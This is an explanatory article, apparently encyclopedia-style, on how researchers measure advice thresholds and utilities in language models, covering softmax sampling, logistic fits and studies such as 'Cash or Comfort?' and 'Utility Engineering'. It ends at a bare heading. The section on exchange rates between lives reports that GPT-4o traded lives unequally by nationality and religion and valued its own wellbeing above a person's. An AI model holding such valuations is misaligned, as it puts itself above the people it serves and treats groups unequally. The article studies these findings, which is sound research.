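# Advice thresholds in language models and whether they measure stable utilities

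## Advice thresholds, preferences and utilities

An advice threshold is the value of some quantity, such as a price, a payment or a risk, at which a language model's advice switches from one answer to another. Researchers find it by asking the same question many times and changing only that quantity. They use thresholds to compare models and, more controversially, to infer what a model values. For that inference they use terms from economics and philosophy, where people debated choice and value long before language models existed.

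Suppose a language model assistant manages a user's appointments. When the user arrives for one, the office offers to pay them to wait 60 minutes. A researcher asks the assistant whether the user should accept, at several payment amounts. The assistant advises declining 5, 10 or 15 dollars and accepting 25. At 20 dollars, its repeated answers split about evenly, so with these illustrative figures the advice threshold is 20 dollars.

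This result could mean only that the advice switches at 20 dollars under this prompt, or it could mean that the model values an hour of the user's time at 20 dollars regardless of the question. If the second reading is true, the model should advise against a 15-dollar offer however the researcher phrases it, and should give a figure near 20 when asked for the lowest acceptable payment. The first reading can be correct even if all such predictions fail.

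The example simplifies an experiment by Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025). In *Cash or Comfort?*, they gave six models a prompt about a user who has already paid for an appointment, has nothing else to do that day and can sit in a waiting room with snacks and a bathroom. The models had to answer only Yes or No. The researchers tested 100 payments between €0.10 and €1,000, repeated the experiment five times and fitted a curve to the answers. They defined the price of the wait as the payment at which the curve gave a 50% chance of a Yes. For a 60-minute wait, this price ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

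Those models are old by now, but newer ones disagree too. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested five more recent models on the same wait, with offers of 1 to 25 dollars and a user in each of 193 countries. For users in Europe, the average threshold was about 6 dollars with GLM-5.2 and almost 21 with Claude Haiku 4.5. This disagreement is compatible with the second reading, since two models might value an hour differently, as two people might, but the reading would be open to objection if a single model's threshold were unstable.

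### Preferences and utility numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison in which an agent ranks one thing above another. A utility is a number assigned to each option so that preferred options get higher numbers. How much we can infer from these numbers depends on the information used to assign them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff represent this ranking, and so do 1, 2 and 300. Such numbers are ordinal utilities, which means that only their order carries information, so one cannot average them to evaluate a gamble. For example, an even chance of utilities 2 and 4 averages 3 and seems better than an even chance of 0 and 5, which averages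 2.5. But relabelling the 5 as 10 preserves the order and raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble then seems better.

Cardinal utilities also measure the distances between options, and researchers usually obtain them by offering gambles. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, then Bangkok must get 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. The zero and unit are arbitrary, so Amsterdam could instead get 1 and Cardiff 5, which would put Bangkok at 4. On either scale, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff, a ratio that can't be derived from the traveller's ranking of the cities alone.

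The example threshold of 20 dollars provides much less than this. If more money is better, the threshold implies that "wait for 30 dollars" ranks above "go in now", which ranks above "wait for 10 dollars". It does not determine how far apart the three options are.

Even a full set of cardinal utilities need not describe anything inside the agent. Economists once thought of utility as an amount of pleasure, from which preferences followed. Vilfredo Pareto reversed the order in the early twentieth century because nobody could measure the pleasure accurately. Since then, theorists have started with preferences and constructed the numbers to fit them. Decision theorists therefore say that an agent "can be represented as maximising" utility, meaning that its choices meet certain consistency conditions and so suitable numbers exist. A one-line program that prints Yes whenever the payment reaches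 20 dollars has the same threshold as the assistant in the example. One can write down a utility function for that program too, although nothing in it weighs an hour against money.

Whether a language model does any such weighing is an empirical question. Cedro and colleagues found that several models tended to refuse payments of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 while accepting sums close by. DeepSeek V3 did so noticeably in the waiting-time case. This pattern seems more likely to come from a reaction to round numbers than from a comparison of money with waiting time.

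Researchers can fit a utility function to a model's decisions without knowing what mechanism produces them. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, had models decide whether a patient had a disease, with the option to defer, and separately asked them for the probability of the disease. They then looked for the penalties for a missed case, a false alarm and a deferral that best fitted the decisions. They needed the probabilities because a model that diagnoses illness may be assigning a high probability to the disease or a large penalty to missed cases. They did not assume that the models were rational, and checked afterwards how often the decisions matched the fitted penalties. The penalties that the models reported when asked matched the fitted ones poorly.

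The definition of a preference is also disputed. Most philosophers regard it as a judgement that explains choices, while a rival tradition identifies it with the disposition to choose. The second view suits language models better, because it leaves aside whether they judge or feel anything. But inferring a model's values from its advice thresholds is no easier on this view, because a disposition to advise waiting for 20 dollars has to appear under more than one wording.

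### How a model produces an answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and the software draws the next token at random according to them. This drawing is called sampling. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, write the formula as

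P(i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

where uᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. Suppose that the logit of "Yes" exceeds that of "No" by 1 and that all other tokens are negligible. At temperature 1 the chance of a Yes is 73 per cent. Halving the temperature raises it to 88 per cent, and doubling it lowers it to 62. As the temperature approaches zero, the token with the highest score wins every time.

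The log odds of Yes against No equal the gap between the two logits divided by the temperature. When the gap is zero, the two answers are equally likely at any temperature. For one-word answers, temperature therefore affects how gradually the advice changes as the payment rises, but not the payment at which Yes and No are equally likely.

Buchanan and Foster draw a stronger conclusion from the formula. It has the same form as the random utility model in economics, in which each option has a fixed utility plus a random term and the option with the highest total is chosen. They therefore treat the logits as a utility index that researchers can read directly from any model with open internals, whereas economists have to infer people's utilities. The mathematics is correct, but softmax governs every token a model produces, including the next word of a nursery rhyme, so the shared form alone doesn't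 show that a Yes reflects a preference. Buchanan and Foster also have to assume that one fixed factor converts utility into logits across all prompts. They accept that the architecture doesn't guarantee stability, and they test for it separately.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which changes what the final probability means. The model samples every token of the reasoning, and its answer depends on the resulting text. It may mention typical hourly wages in one run and end with a near-certain Yes, then discuss the tedium of waiting rooms in another and end with a near-certain No. The uncertainty is then in which reasoning the model samples, and the logits of the last word no longer show it. Reasoning can also move the threshold itself. When Cedro and colleagues asked for reasoning first, the price of the hour fell in all six models. It fell from €7.95 to €0.55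 for Mixtral 8x22B but only from €11.09 to €10.50 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Sampling is the main reason the same prompt can give different answers on repeated calls. A few repetitions can miss the variation. If the chance of a Yes is 80 per cent, for example, five calls will all return Yes about one time in three. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but it does not guarantee the same answer next month. He and colleagues, who worked at temperature zero, point out that companies serving models over the internet can change the numerical precision, the infrastructure or the model itself without notice. If the scores for Yes and No are nearly tied, a slight change in either can reverse the answer.

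### Stated and revealed preference

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which they infer from answers to hypothetical questions, from revealed preferences, which they infer from choices that have consequences. For example, a commuter states a preference by saying in a survey that saving an hour is worth 20 dollars, and reveals one by paying a 20-dollar toll to save the hour. People's stated and revealed preferences often differ.

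By this standard the waiting-time answer is a stated preference. The model picks Yes or No, but no user waits and no money changes hands. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, make this criticism of most research on the preferences of AI systems. In their experiments, 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. For instance, a model might choose between a shorter and a longer list of words to alphabetise, and then had to sort the list it chose. The choice has a real consequence because it determines what the model does next. Comparing these experiments with paid experiments on people also assumes that the extra sorting is a burden to the model, as a toll is to a driver.

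Other researchers use "revealed" differently. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) defines a stated preference as a principle that a model endorses in general terms, and a revealed preference as its decision in a concrete scenario. For example, a model might say whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then decide what to do in a trolley scenario. Wang and colleagues object that the trolley scenario is as hypothetical as the principle. Buchanan and Foster use the term even more loosely, counting any single-token choice from a menu as revealed. Readers who see the word in a paper's title therefore have to check what consequences, if any, the model's answers had.

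Research on the contrast between principles and scenarios has found a problem that bears directly on thresholds. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the rankings implied by their choices in described dilemmas. With a forced choice in both settings, the rank correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, because the researchers excluded those answers, leaving only the firmer comparisons. When models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

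The waiting-time prompt allows only Yes or No. If a model answers No at 1 dollar and Yes at 100 dollars, its advice must switch somewhere in between, even if it would have answered "it depends on the user" at every price when given that option.

If an assistant had the authority to accept real offers, its decisions would have consequences, mostly for the user. A threshold computed from records of those decisions would be better evidence of how the assistant acts than its answers to any number of hypothetical scenarios.

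### What makes a utility stable

A model has stable utilities if one assignment of utilities accounts for its choices across wordings, question formats and situations that leave the outcomes unchanged. In the example, the outcomes are an hour's wait with a certain payment and no wait without it, for a particular user on a particular day. The researcher keeps these outcomes and the model version fixed and changes the prompt, for example by listing the options in another order or asking for a price instead of a Yes. If one set of numbers still fits the answers, apart from some random variation, that supports the second reading. If each version of the question needs its own numbers, the researcher has only a list of thresholds.

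Only irrelevant changes count in this test. An assistant that demands more money when the user has a train to catch is responding to what the user could lose by waiting, as we would expect if it had a stable utility. But it is hard to say which changes are relevant. The philosopher John Broome argues that if the context of a choice alters how the agent perceives an option, the description of the option should include the context. This is reasonable, but applied freely it can make any set of choices look consistent, since a researcher can always treat two wordings as two different options. The test is therefore informative only if the researcher decides what counts as the same outcome before looking at the answers.

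He and colleagues made both kinds of change in their study. Moving the user to another country changes facts that plausibly matter, such as hourly pay. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the threshold averaged 2.3 dollars for African countries and 6.6 for European ones, and differences in mean income accounted for about four fifths of the variation between countries. People may well object that such advice is unfair, and He and colleagues take no position on that, but it is not evidence of instability. Paraphrasing the prompt, by contrast, changes nothing about the wait. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 gave similar thresholds under all three wordings tested. Mistral Large 3 gave continental averages between 9 and 18 dollars under two of the wordings, but under the third it gave 25 dollars, the top of the range, for all 193 countries.

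A single reversed answer is weaker evidence than a shift of that size. Cedro and colleagues found that one white space in the prompt determined whether Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted or rejected an offer at temperature zero. That is alarming in an assistant, but the threshold may hardly have moved if the offer was close to it. Buchanan and Foster similarly found that a model's ranking of investments was fairly stable, while the strength of its preferences changed with irrelevant features of the menu. The change was visible only where the model was close to indifferent. An advice threshold is by definition a point of indifference, so even a model with otherwise orderly rankings can be expected to shift its threshold by a few cents under irrelevant changes, but not from below 18 dollars to the 25-dollar ceiling.

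## What a switching point measures

The simplest way to find a threshold is a price ladder, in which the researcher asks about a series of fixed amounts and notes where the answers change. He et al. spaced their 49 offers 50 cents apart, so a clean switch locates the threshold to within 50 cents. Bisection needs fewer questions. It starts in the middle of the range and moves up after a No and down after a Yes, halving the interval each time. Six questions would narrow a range of 1 to 25 dollars to less than 40 cents.

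Bisection is reliable only if the answers switch once and contain little noise, because a single stray answer sends the rest of the search into the wrong half. Cedro and colleagues observed refusals of round sums, which would be enough to cause this. They spaced their payments evenly on a logarithmic scale from €0.10 to €1,000, whose midpoint is exactly €10. If a model accepts nearly everything above €2 but refuses €10 and €100, bisection tries €10, then €100, and ends up just above €100. DeepSeek V3 had roughly this pattern, but its fitted price for an hour's wait was €1.82.

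Researchers can repeat the question at each amount and fit a curve to all the replies, rather than rely on single answers. Keeling, Street and colleagues did this in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), using a game based on animal research in which biologists observe how much cold an animal will tolerate for tastier food. Models chose 1, 2 or 3 and earned that many points, but choosing 3 also brought "a momentary feeling of pain", which the prompt rated from 1 to 10. The researchers asked 50 times at each pain level and calculated the level at which a model would choose 3 half the time. Cedro and colleagues adopted this definition and replaced the points and pain with money and inconvenience.

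### Location and slope

The fitted curve is usually logistic, an S-shape that runs between 0 and 1. Suppose that a user can pay t dollars to skip an hour's wait, and an assistant advises whether to pay. The chance of a Yes falls as the cost t rises:

Pr(yes | t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α − βt)))

Here α is the log odds of a Yes when skipping the wait is free, and β is the amount by which each extra dollar lowers them. The log odds at cost t are α − βt. At the threshold the two answers are equally likely, so the log odds are zero and t = α/β. With α = 10 and β = 0.5, the threshold is 20 dollars. When the user receives the money instead of paying it, both terms change sign, but the threshold is still α/β.

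The ratio α/β sets the threshold, and β sets how sharply the answer switches there. Near the threshold, each extra dollar lowers the chance of a Yes by about β/4, or 12.5 percentage points in this example. With α = 100 and β = 5, the threshold is still 20 dollars, but the chance of a Yes drops from 90% to 10% within about 90 cents instead of 9 dollars. Neither the ratio nor β isolates the value of the hour. For instance, a general tendency to say Yes would raise α and move the threshold even if it had nothing to do with waiting.

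Sometimes the slope has no finite best estimate. On a second scale, with verbal labels from "extremely mild" to "excruciating", Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer never varied between runs at the same level. Statisticians call this perfect separation. A steeper curve always fits such data better, and any threshold between the last level with one answer and the first level with the other fits equally well. Any finite estimate of the slope therefore depends on an added assumption, such as a prior that disfavours extreme values.

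When amounts span several orders of magnitude, a researcher can use the logarithm of the amount in the formula, which makes the threshold exp(α/β). *Putting a Price on Immobility* (2025) does this for people offered money to give up access to food delivery. Its 50% point is a median for a sample of consumers, who may each have a firm but different price, whereas a language model's 50% point describes repeated answers from one system.

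### The prices in *Cash or Comfort?*

Cedro and colleagues fitted curves for four inconveniences: waiting for an appointment, walking to a relocated appointment, waiting for a food delivery with nothing to eat at home, and receiving an electric shock at a percentage of the user's pain tolerance. They ran all six models at temperature 1 and used 500 answers for each curve. The table gives the resulting prices in euros.

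| Model | 60-minute wait | 5 km walk | 60-minute wait for food | Shock at 50% of tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 1.64 | 4.19 | 1.07 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 2.57 | 2.15 | 1.86 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.82 | 4.03 | 5.93 | 1.33 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 2.84 | below 0.10 | above 1,000 |
| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 22.25 | 23.18 | 148.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 8.57 | 52.47 | 4.77 |

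To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers refitted each curve to 2,000 resampled sets of answers. The standard deviation was €0.70 for Claude's hour in the waiting room and about €30 for GPT-4o's electric shock. These figures measure the randomness of answers to one prompt, not how much the price might change with different wording.

Some of the prices are consistent with each other. Every model except Mixtral priced an hour without food above an hour in a waiting room. Cedro and colleagues also note that walking 5 km takes about an hour, and find that five of the six models gave the walk and the wait prices of a similar order, with GPT-4o as the exception. This holds for the differences in euros, but Gemini's prices are further apart in relative terms. It priced the walk at almost 13 times the wait, compared with about 4 times for GPT-4o.

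Each model, in at least one scenario, tended to refuse or undervalue money offered for no inconvenience, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. When the researchers asked the models why, their responses often described the offer as suspicious. People react to free money in a similar way. If this explanation is right, the payment both compensates the user and suggests a hidden catch, so a threshold would depend partly on how trustworthy the offer seems. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the effect in DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o and reduced it in three other models.

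### Thresholds outside the tested range

Two of Mixtral's cells contain a bound instead of a price, because the model accepted even the smallest payments for the delayed meal and refused every payment for the shock. The refusals could mean that its price for the shock is €5,000, or that it would never advise accepting a painful shock for money. We can't tell which from sums up to €1,000. The difference matters because a model that never accepts has no exchange rate between money and pain.

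A model's answers can shift as the amount at stake changes without most of them ever switching. GPT-4o mini chose the maximum points significantly less often as the threatened pain increased, but Keeling and colleagues found no level on the numerical scale after which most of its answers switched. They could not extend the scale because it ended at the worst pain imaginable, whereas with money one can usually test a larger sum. One can instead extend the fitted curve until it reaches one half, but this assumes that the logistic shape holds beyond the tested amounts. If the answers hardly respond to the amount, β is close to zero, and dividing by it can produce almost any threshold.

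Treating a bound as a measurement can badly distort averages. Cedro et al. list an average price of €192.96 for the shock, which can be reproduced only by entering Mixtral's "above 1,000" as exactly 1,000. Without Mixtral, the average is about €32. He et al. likewise set every threshold above 25 dollars to 25 and every threshold below 1 dollar to 1, and acknowledge that this may distort their averages. Under one wording, Claude Haiku 4.5 received the 25-dollar maximum for most countries, so its true average could be well above the reported one. A median, or a statistical model that treats such values as bounds, would be less sensitive to the arbitrary limits of the range.

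### What one threshold identifies

Suppose that the researcher has found a clean threshold of 20 dollars for a 60-minute wait. Let p be the payment in dollars and m the length of the wait in minutes, and let declining have a utility of zero. Two possible utilities for accepting are:

Linear: p − 20(m/60)

Quadratic: p − 20(m/60)²

The linear and quadratic utilities are both zero at 20 dollars for 60 minutes, so both predict the observed threshold. For 120 minutes, the linear utility predicts a threshold of 40 dollars and the quadratic one predicts 80. They differ even for one extra minute after the first hour, which costs about 33 cents under the linear utility and 67 cents under the quadratic one.

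The threshold is therefore a local exchange rate. It implies that 20 dollars offsets 60 minutes for this user under this prompt, with everything else held fixed. Applying a rate of 20 dollars an hour to other waits assumes that the utility is linear.

Asking about 120 minutes would distinguish between these two utilities, but even a full set of accept-or-decline thresholds can fit more than one utility. Consider √p − √20 × (m/60). It is zero whenever p = 20(m/60)², so it gives the same threshold as the quadratic utility for a wait of any length. Under the square-root utility, however, every minute is equally unpleasant and each additional dollar is worth less than the one before. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to offer a choice between two paid waits, such as 40 dollars for one hour or 100 dollars for two. Both offers have the same quadratic utility, but the shorter wait has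 the higher square-root utility.

The models in *Cash or Comfort?* differed in how the sum they accepted scaled with time or distance. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted €0.20 for one hour and about €1 for up to five hours, which fits a constant hourly rate. Llama 3.3 70B had a threshold of €0.96 for one hour but also accepted about €1 for up to five hours, where a constant rate would have required €4.80. Its one-hour threshold was also the same whether the user was seeing a doctor, a lawyer or a hairdresser. Llama's threshold seems closer to a minimum acceptable sum than a price per hour, although it was higher when the user was hungry. Mixtral accepted €2.84 for a 5 km walk but refused €1,000 for 10 km, far more than a constant rate per kilometre would require. However, €1,000 is one of the round sums that some models refused anyway.

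### Temperature and reasoning

For one-word answers, temperature divides α and β by the same number. If α = 10 and β = 0.5 at a temperature of 1, raising the temperature to 2 changes them to 5 and 0.25. The ratio α/β is still 20, but the range over which the advice changes from 90% Yes to 10% doubles to about 18 dollars. Anything else that multiplies both internal scores by the same positive number also rescales this range without changing the ratio. The slope therefore depends partly on the sampling settings, so a shallow slope is weak evidence that a model is undecided about the trade-off.

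This guarantee no longer holds when the model reasons before answering. Suppose a user is offered money to wait, and the model's reasoning follows one of three lines. In 45% of runs, it compares the payment with typical wages and answers Yes at 25 dollars or more. In 30%, its reasoning is that the user has nothing else to do, and in 25%, that the waiting room is comfortable. In both of these cases, it answers Yes at 10 dollars or more. Between 10 and 25 dollars, the chance of a Yes is therefore 55%, so the threshold is 10 dollars.

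If we assume for simplicity that one early token determines which line the model follows, halving the temperature squares the three shares and rescales them to sum to one, which gives 57%, 25% and 18%. The chance of a Yes between 10 and 25 dollars falls to 43%, and the threshold jumps to 25 dollars. The lower temperature has only made the most common line more common, and the trade-off between money and time within each line is unchanged. The combined curve is also nearly flat between 10 and 25 dollars, a shape that a single logistic curve would fit poorly.

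Cedro and colleagues found that the boundary between acceptance and refusal became noisier in all six models when the researchers asked for reasoning first. A mixture of lines of reasoning with different thresholds would produce that result, but the boundaries alone do not show how many lines of reasoning there were. A researcher could check by grouping the written reasoning by its main argument and estimating a threshold for each group.

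### Willingness to pay for several attributes

A threshold covers one quantity at a time, but many real choices involve several. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two hotel rooms on a user's behalf. The rooms differed in view, floor, access to the hotel club, minibar, smartphone, cancellation terms and price, which ranged from 1,600 to 3,200 Hong Kong dollars (HK$) a night. The researchers paired all 480 possible rooms at random into 240 choices and ran the main tests at temperature zero.

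They then fitted a random utility model in which the utility of a room is the sum of a constant for its position as option A or B, the value of each attribute times its coefficient, and a random term. Willingness to pay for an attribute is its coefficient divided by the size of the price coefficient. Like α/β, this ratio stays the same if all the coefficients are multiplied by the same number. The attributes come from a study of people by Masiero, Heo and Pan (2015), and the table compares some results from the two studies in HK$.

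| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

All three models valued the view less than people did, and valued the club and free cancellation more. Reusens and colleagues use the human figures only as a scale for comparison, not as correct answers.

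The additive model assumes that an attribute is worth the same in every room. Club access, which includes evening cocktails, must add as much value when the minibar already contains wine as when it doesn't. An extra HK$100 must matter as much at HK$1,600 as at HK$3,100, so the model can't represent a budget limit. *Valuing Time in Silicon* (2025) relies on the same assumption when it divides a time coefficient by a cost coefficient to get a model's value of travel time. If the true utility were the quadratic one above, no single rate would be correct.

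The estimates in the Llama column depend heavily on the assumption that the values of different attributes add up. No two rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600, yet the estimates for club access and free cancellation are both higher than that. At the estimated value of club access, HK$1,874, no price gap in the study was large enough to make Llama switch to the cheaper room when the rooms differed only in price and club access. The estimate therefore depends on pairs in which other attributes also differed. The logistic model explained Gemini's choices better than Llama's, but even a close fit would not establish that the values add up. Testing this would require adding terms to the model for combinations of attributes, such as club access and the minibar.

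The estimates became far more extreme when the prompt described the user. For a business traveller whose company was paying, Gemini's estimated willingness to pay for the club was HK$92,562. When price barely affects the choice, the price coefficient in the denominator is close to zero and the ratio becomes very large, so the figure is better read as a sign that Gemini nearly ignored the price. When the researchers added three past choices of the more expensive room, the price coefficient turned positive, as though Gemini preferred to pay more, and they did not report a willingness to pay. For a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, so the data were again perfectly separated and the researchers could not estimate the model.

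Even without a persona, the estimates depended on how the choice was presented. Llama's figure for the view fell from 511 to 193 when the two rooms changed places, and its figure for the club fell from 1,874 to 864 when the prompt no longer mentioned the breakfast and cocktails. Raising the temperature to 0.7 gave broadly similar values, with the widest spread for Llama. Reusens and colleagues point out that their numbers are average marginal values, not switching thresholds. Each number summarises many choices between different rooms, and the price at which a model would switch between two particular rooms could be quite different.

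### Separating noise from utility

Ratios such as α/β avoid a problem that arises when researchers estimate the utilities themselves. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, analyses this problem for choices with uncertain outcomes. In his model, each option has an expected utility, the average utility of its possible outcomes weighted by the probabilities the decision-maker assigns to them. The log odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference between their expected utilities multiplied by a number called the sensitivity. At zero sensitivity the decision-maker chooses at random, and at very high sensitivity they nearly always choose the option with the higher expected utility.

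The choices determine only the product of the sensitivity and the utility difference. If a model picks one of two options 88% of the time, the log odds are about 2. That is consistent with a sensitivity of 10 and a utility difference of 0.2, or a sensitivity of 4 and a difference of 0.5. The model may be choosing precisely between options with similar utilities, or more noisily between options whose utilities differ more. Helzner fixes the utility scale by convention, giving the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. This fixes the scale of the sensitivity only relative to that set of outcomes, so he compares sensitivities only within one experimental design.

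The convention doesn't settle the utilities of the outcomes in between, because different combinations of beliefs and utilities can predict almost the same choices, as in the medical decisions that Yamin and colleagues studied. In simulations where Helzner knew the true values, he estimated the sensitivity well but the beliefs and utilities poorly. He proves that a sufficiently varied set of gambles with stated probabilities, which leave no beliefs to estimate, identifies the utilities in principle. But when he replaced 25 of 50 choices with such gambles, the uncertainty intervals for the utilities narrowed by less than 1%.

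He then applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at five temperatures. The models chose which insurance claim to investigate in one task and which urn gamble to take in the other. GPT-4o's estimated sensitivity declined as the temperature rose, falling in the urn task from about 110 at zero to 52 at 1.5. He found no clear trend for Claude in either task, but the insurance test was too imprecise to reliably detect even a decline as large as GPT-4o's.

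The estimate at temperature zero is informative because sampling adds no randomness to the choices. If GPT-4o had always chosen the option with the highest fitted expected utility, the data would have set no upper limit on its sensitivity, and only the prior would have kept the estimate finite. Any choices that departed from the fitted ranking count as noise in the estimate, but they could come from the order of the options or from a consistent preference that the fitted utilities miss. Helzner therefore warns that a low sensitivity may mean that a model is maximising a different value function, and choice data alone may not be enough to tell which explanation is right.

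## When choices can be described by a utility function

Estimating a willingness to pay or a sensitivity requires assuming that some utility function fits the choices. Economists test this assumption by checking whether the choices satisfy axioms, which are consistency conditions. Different axioms justify different kinds of utility function.

Completeness requires a decision-maker to rank any two options or be indifferent between them. An assistant fails this condition if it insists that nobody can compare being paid 20 dollars to wait an hour with going straight in. Transitivity requires a decision-maker who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Suppose the assistant prefers the paid wait to going straight in, and going straight in to being paid 15 dollars to walk 5 km. If it also prefers the paid walk to the paid wait, its choices form a cycle, and a trader could charge it a small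 fee for each swap and lead it around the cycle indefinitely. For a finite list of options, completeness and transitivity are enough for an ordinal utility, because one can number the options from least to most preferred.

Monotonicity requires that more of a good thing be better. An assistant that advises accepting 20 dollars should also advise accepting 25 for the same wait. The utility then rises with the payment, so the advice on a price ladder switches at most once. The models that refused exactly €100 while accepting nearby sums violated monotonicity. Violating it isn't necessarily irrational, since someone who finds large payments suspicious can still rank all the offers without a cycle.

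Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires that adding an option leave the odds between the existing options unchanged. Suppose the assistant recommends the 20-dollar wait twice as often as going straight in, and the office then adds a worse offer of 10 dollars for the same wait. Under IIA, the odds between the original two options stay at two to one. If IIA holds across all menus, the log odds can serve as utility differences on a common scale. These differences provide more information than a ranking, but they depend on the choices being equally noisy everywhere.

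Cardinal utilities for gambles require two further axioms, continuity and independence. Independence, which is unrelated to IIA despite its name, requires that mixing two options with the same chance of a third outcome never reverses the preference between them. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests both axioms on language models, and its continuity test resembles a search for an advice threshold, because a model should switch only once from a gamble to a sure outcome. For these two tests, however, the researchers told the models to maximise money, so a high score shows that a model can apply a goal it has been given, not that it has a utility of its own.

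### From pairwise choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the most ambitious case that language models have utilities in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid striking the Earth. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only A or B as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times at temperature 1, presenting the outcomes in both orders to cancel out any preference for a letter.

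To turn the answers into utilities, they used a model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome a normally distributed utility with a mean μ and a variance σ², and the outcome with the higher draw wins. The chance of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, x wins 84% of the time. Raising both variances to 2 lowers this to 69%. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the answers.

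Outcome x is chosen over y more than half the time exactly when x has the higher mean utility, whatever the variances. The fitted utilities therefore form a ranking, and any cycle in the answers counts as an error. Mazeika and colleagues measured how often this ranking predicted the model's majority answer on test pairs, and found that accuracy rose steadily with model scale. The chance of a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for coin flips. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility.

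These results are good evidence that the answers of large models have a common structure. But the outcomes differ enormously in importance, and a model doesn't need subtle values to prefer poverty reduction to a kayak, or a kayak to an asteroid strike. Cycles are more likely when the options are close or in conflict. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reports how five models chose between moral principles in 12 sets of scenarios that varied in severity and order. Of the 60 combinations of model and set, 36 fitted a single ranking, and only 8 did so with every choice probability at or beyond 90%. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of 12 sets fitting. This test is stricter than counting cycles, because one misplaced comparison can disqualify a whole set.

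The evidence for completeness is weaker, because the researchers forced the models to choose. Mazeika and colleagues used how decisive the answers were as a proxy for completeness. Buchanan and Foster measured the probability that the model would produce one of the permitted letters, and *Sparks of Rationality* repeated each question with the options swapped.

### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely discussed results in *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates between human lives. Mazeika and colleagues estimated utilities for different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

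U(N) = a ln N + b

Here N is the number of lives, and a and b are constants for that country. To find an exchange rate, they set two countries' curves equal and solved for one value of N. They calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and, in a similar comparison, about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. They also reported that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

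The only observations in this procedure are the A and B answers. The utilities are estimated from those answers using the Thurstonian model, the curves are estimated from the utilities, and the exchange rate is calculated from the quantities at which two curves give equal utility. The procedure can therefore estimate that GPT-4o values ten American lives the same as one Japanese life even if GPT-4o never faced that choice. Such a rate is an interpolation if the quantities tested lie on both sides of it, and an extrapolation otherwise.

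The logarithm also magnifies small errors. If a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for Japan, the exchange rate is about ten American lives to one Japanese life. If a is 0.5 for both, the same gap in b gives a rate of about a hundred to one. If the two values of a differ, the exchange rate depends on the number of lives. With a equal to 1 for the United States and 0.5 for Japan, about ten American lives would offset one Japanese life, but about a hundred American lives would offset a hundred Japanese lives.

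Mazeika and colleagues report that the logarithmic curves often fit very closely, but they left out any good whose curve fitted poorly, so the published rates come from the cases where the method worked best. In the method's favour, an exchange rate requires only that two quantities have equal utility. Changing the utilities in any way that preserves their order would leave the rate the same, so it doesn't depend on the distances between them being meaningful.

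A more direct test would ask GPT-4o to choose between one Japanese life and 5 American lives, then 10, then 20, and look for a switch near the predicted number. The researchers did something like this for money and time. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of up to 60 months, then fitted a logistic curve to find the indifference point for each delay. These indifference points are ordinary thresholds, each estimated from the models' answers with a single fitted curve. GPT-4o's thresholds closely followed a hyperbolic discount curve, which many studies also find in people. The researchers again left models without consistent thresholds out of the main analysis.

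### Why softmax guarantees a utility for every prompt

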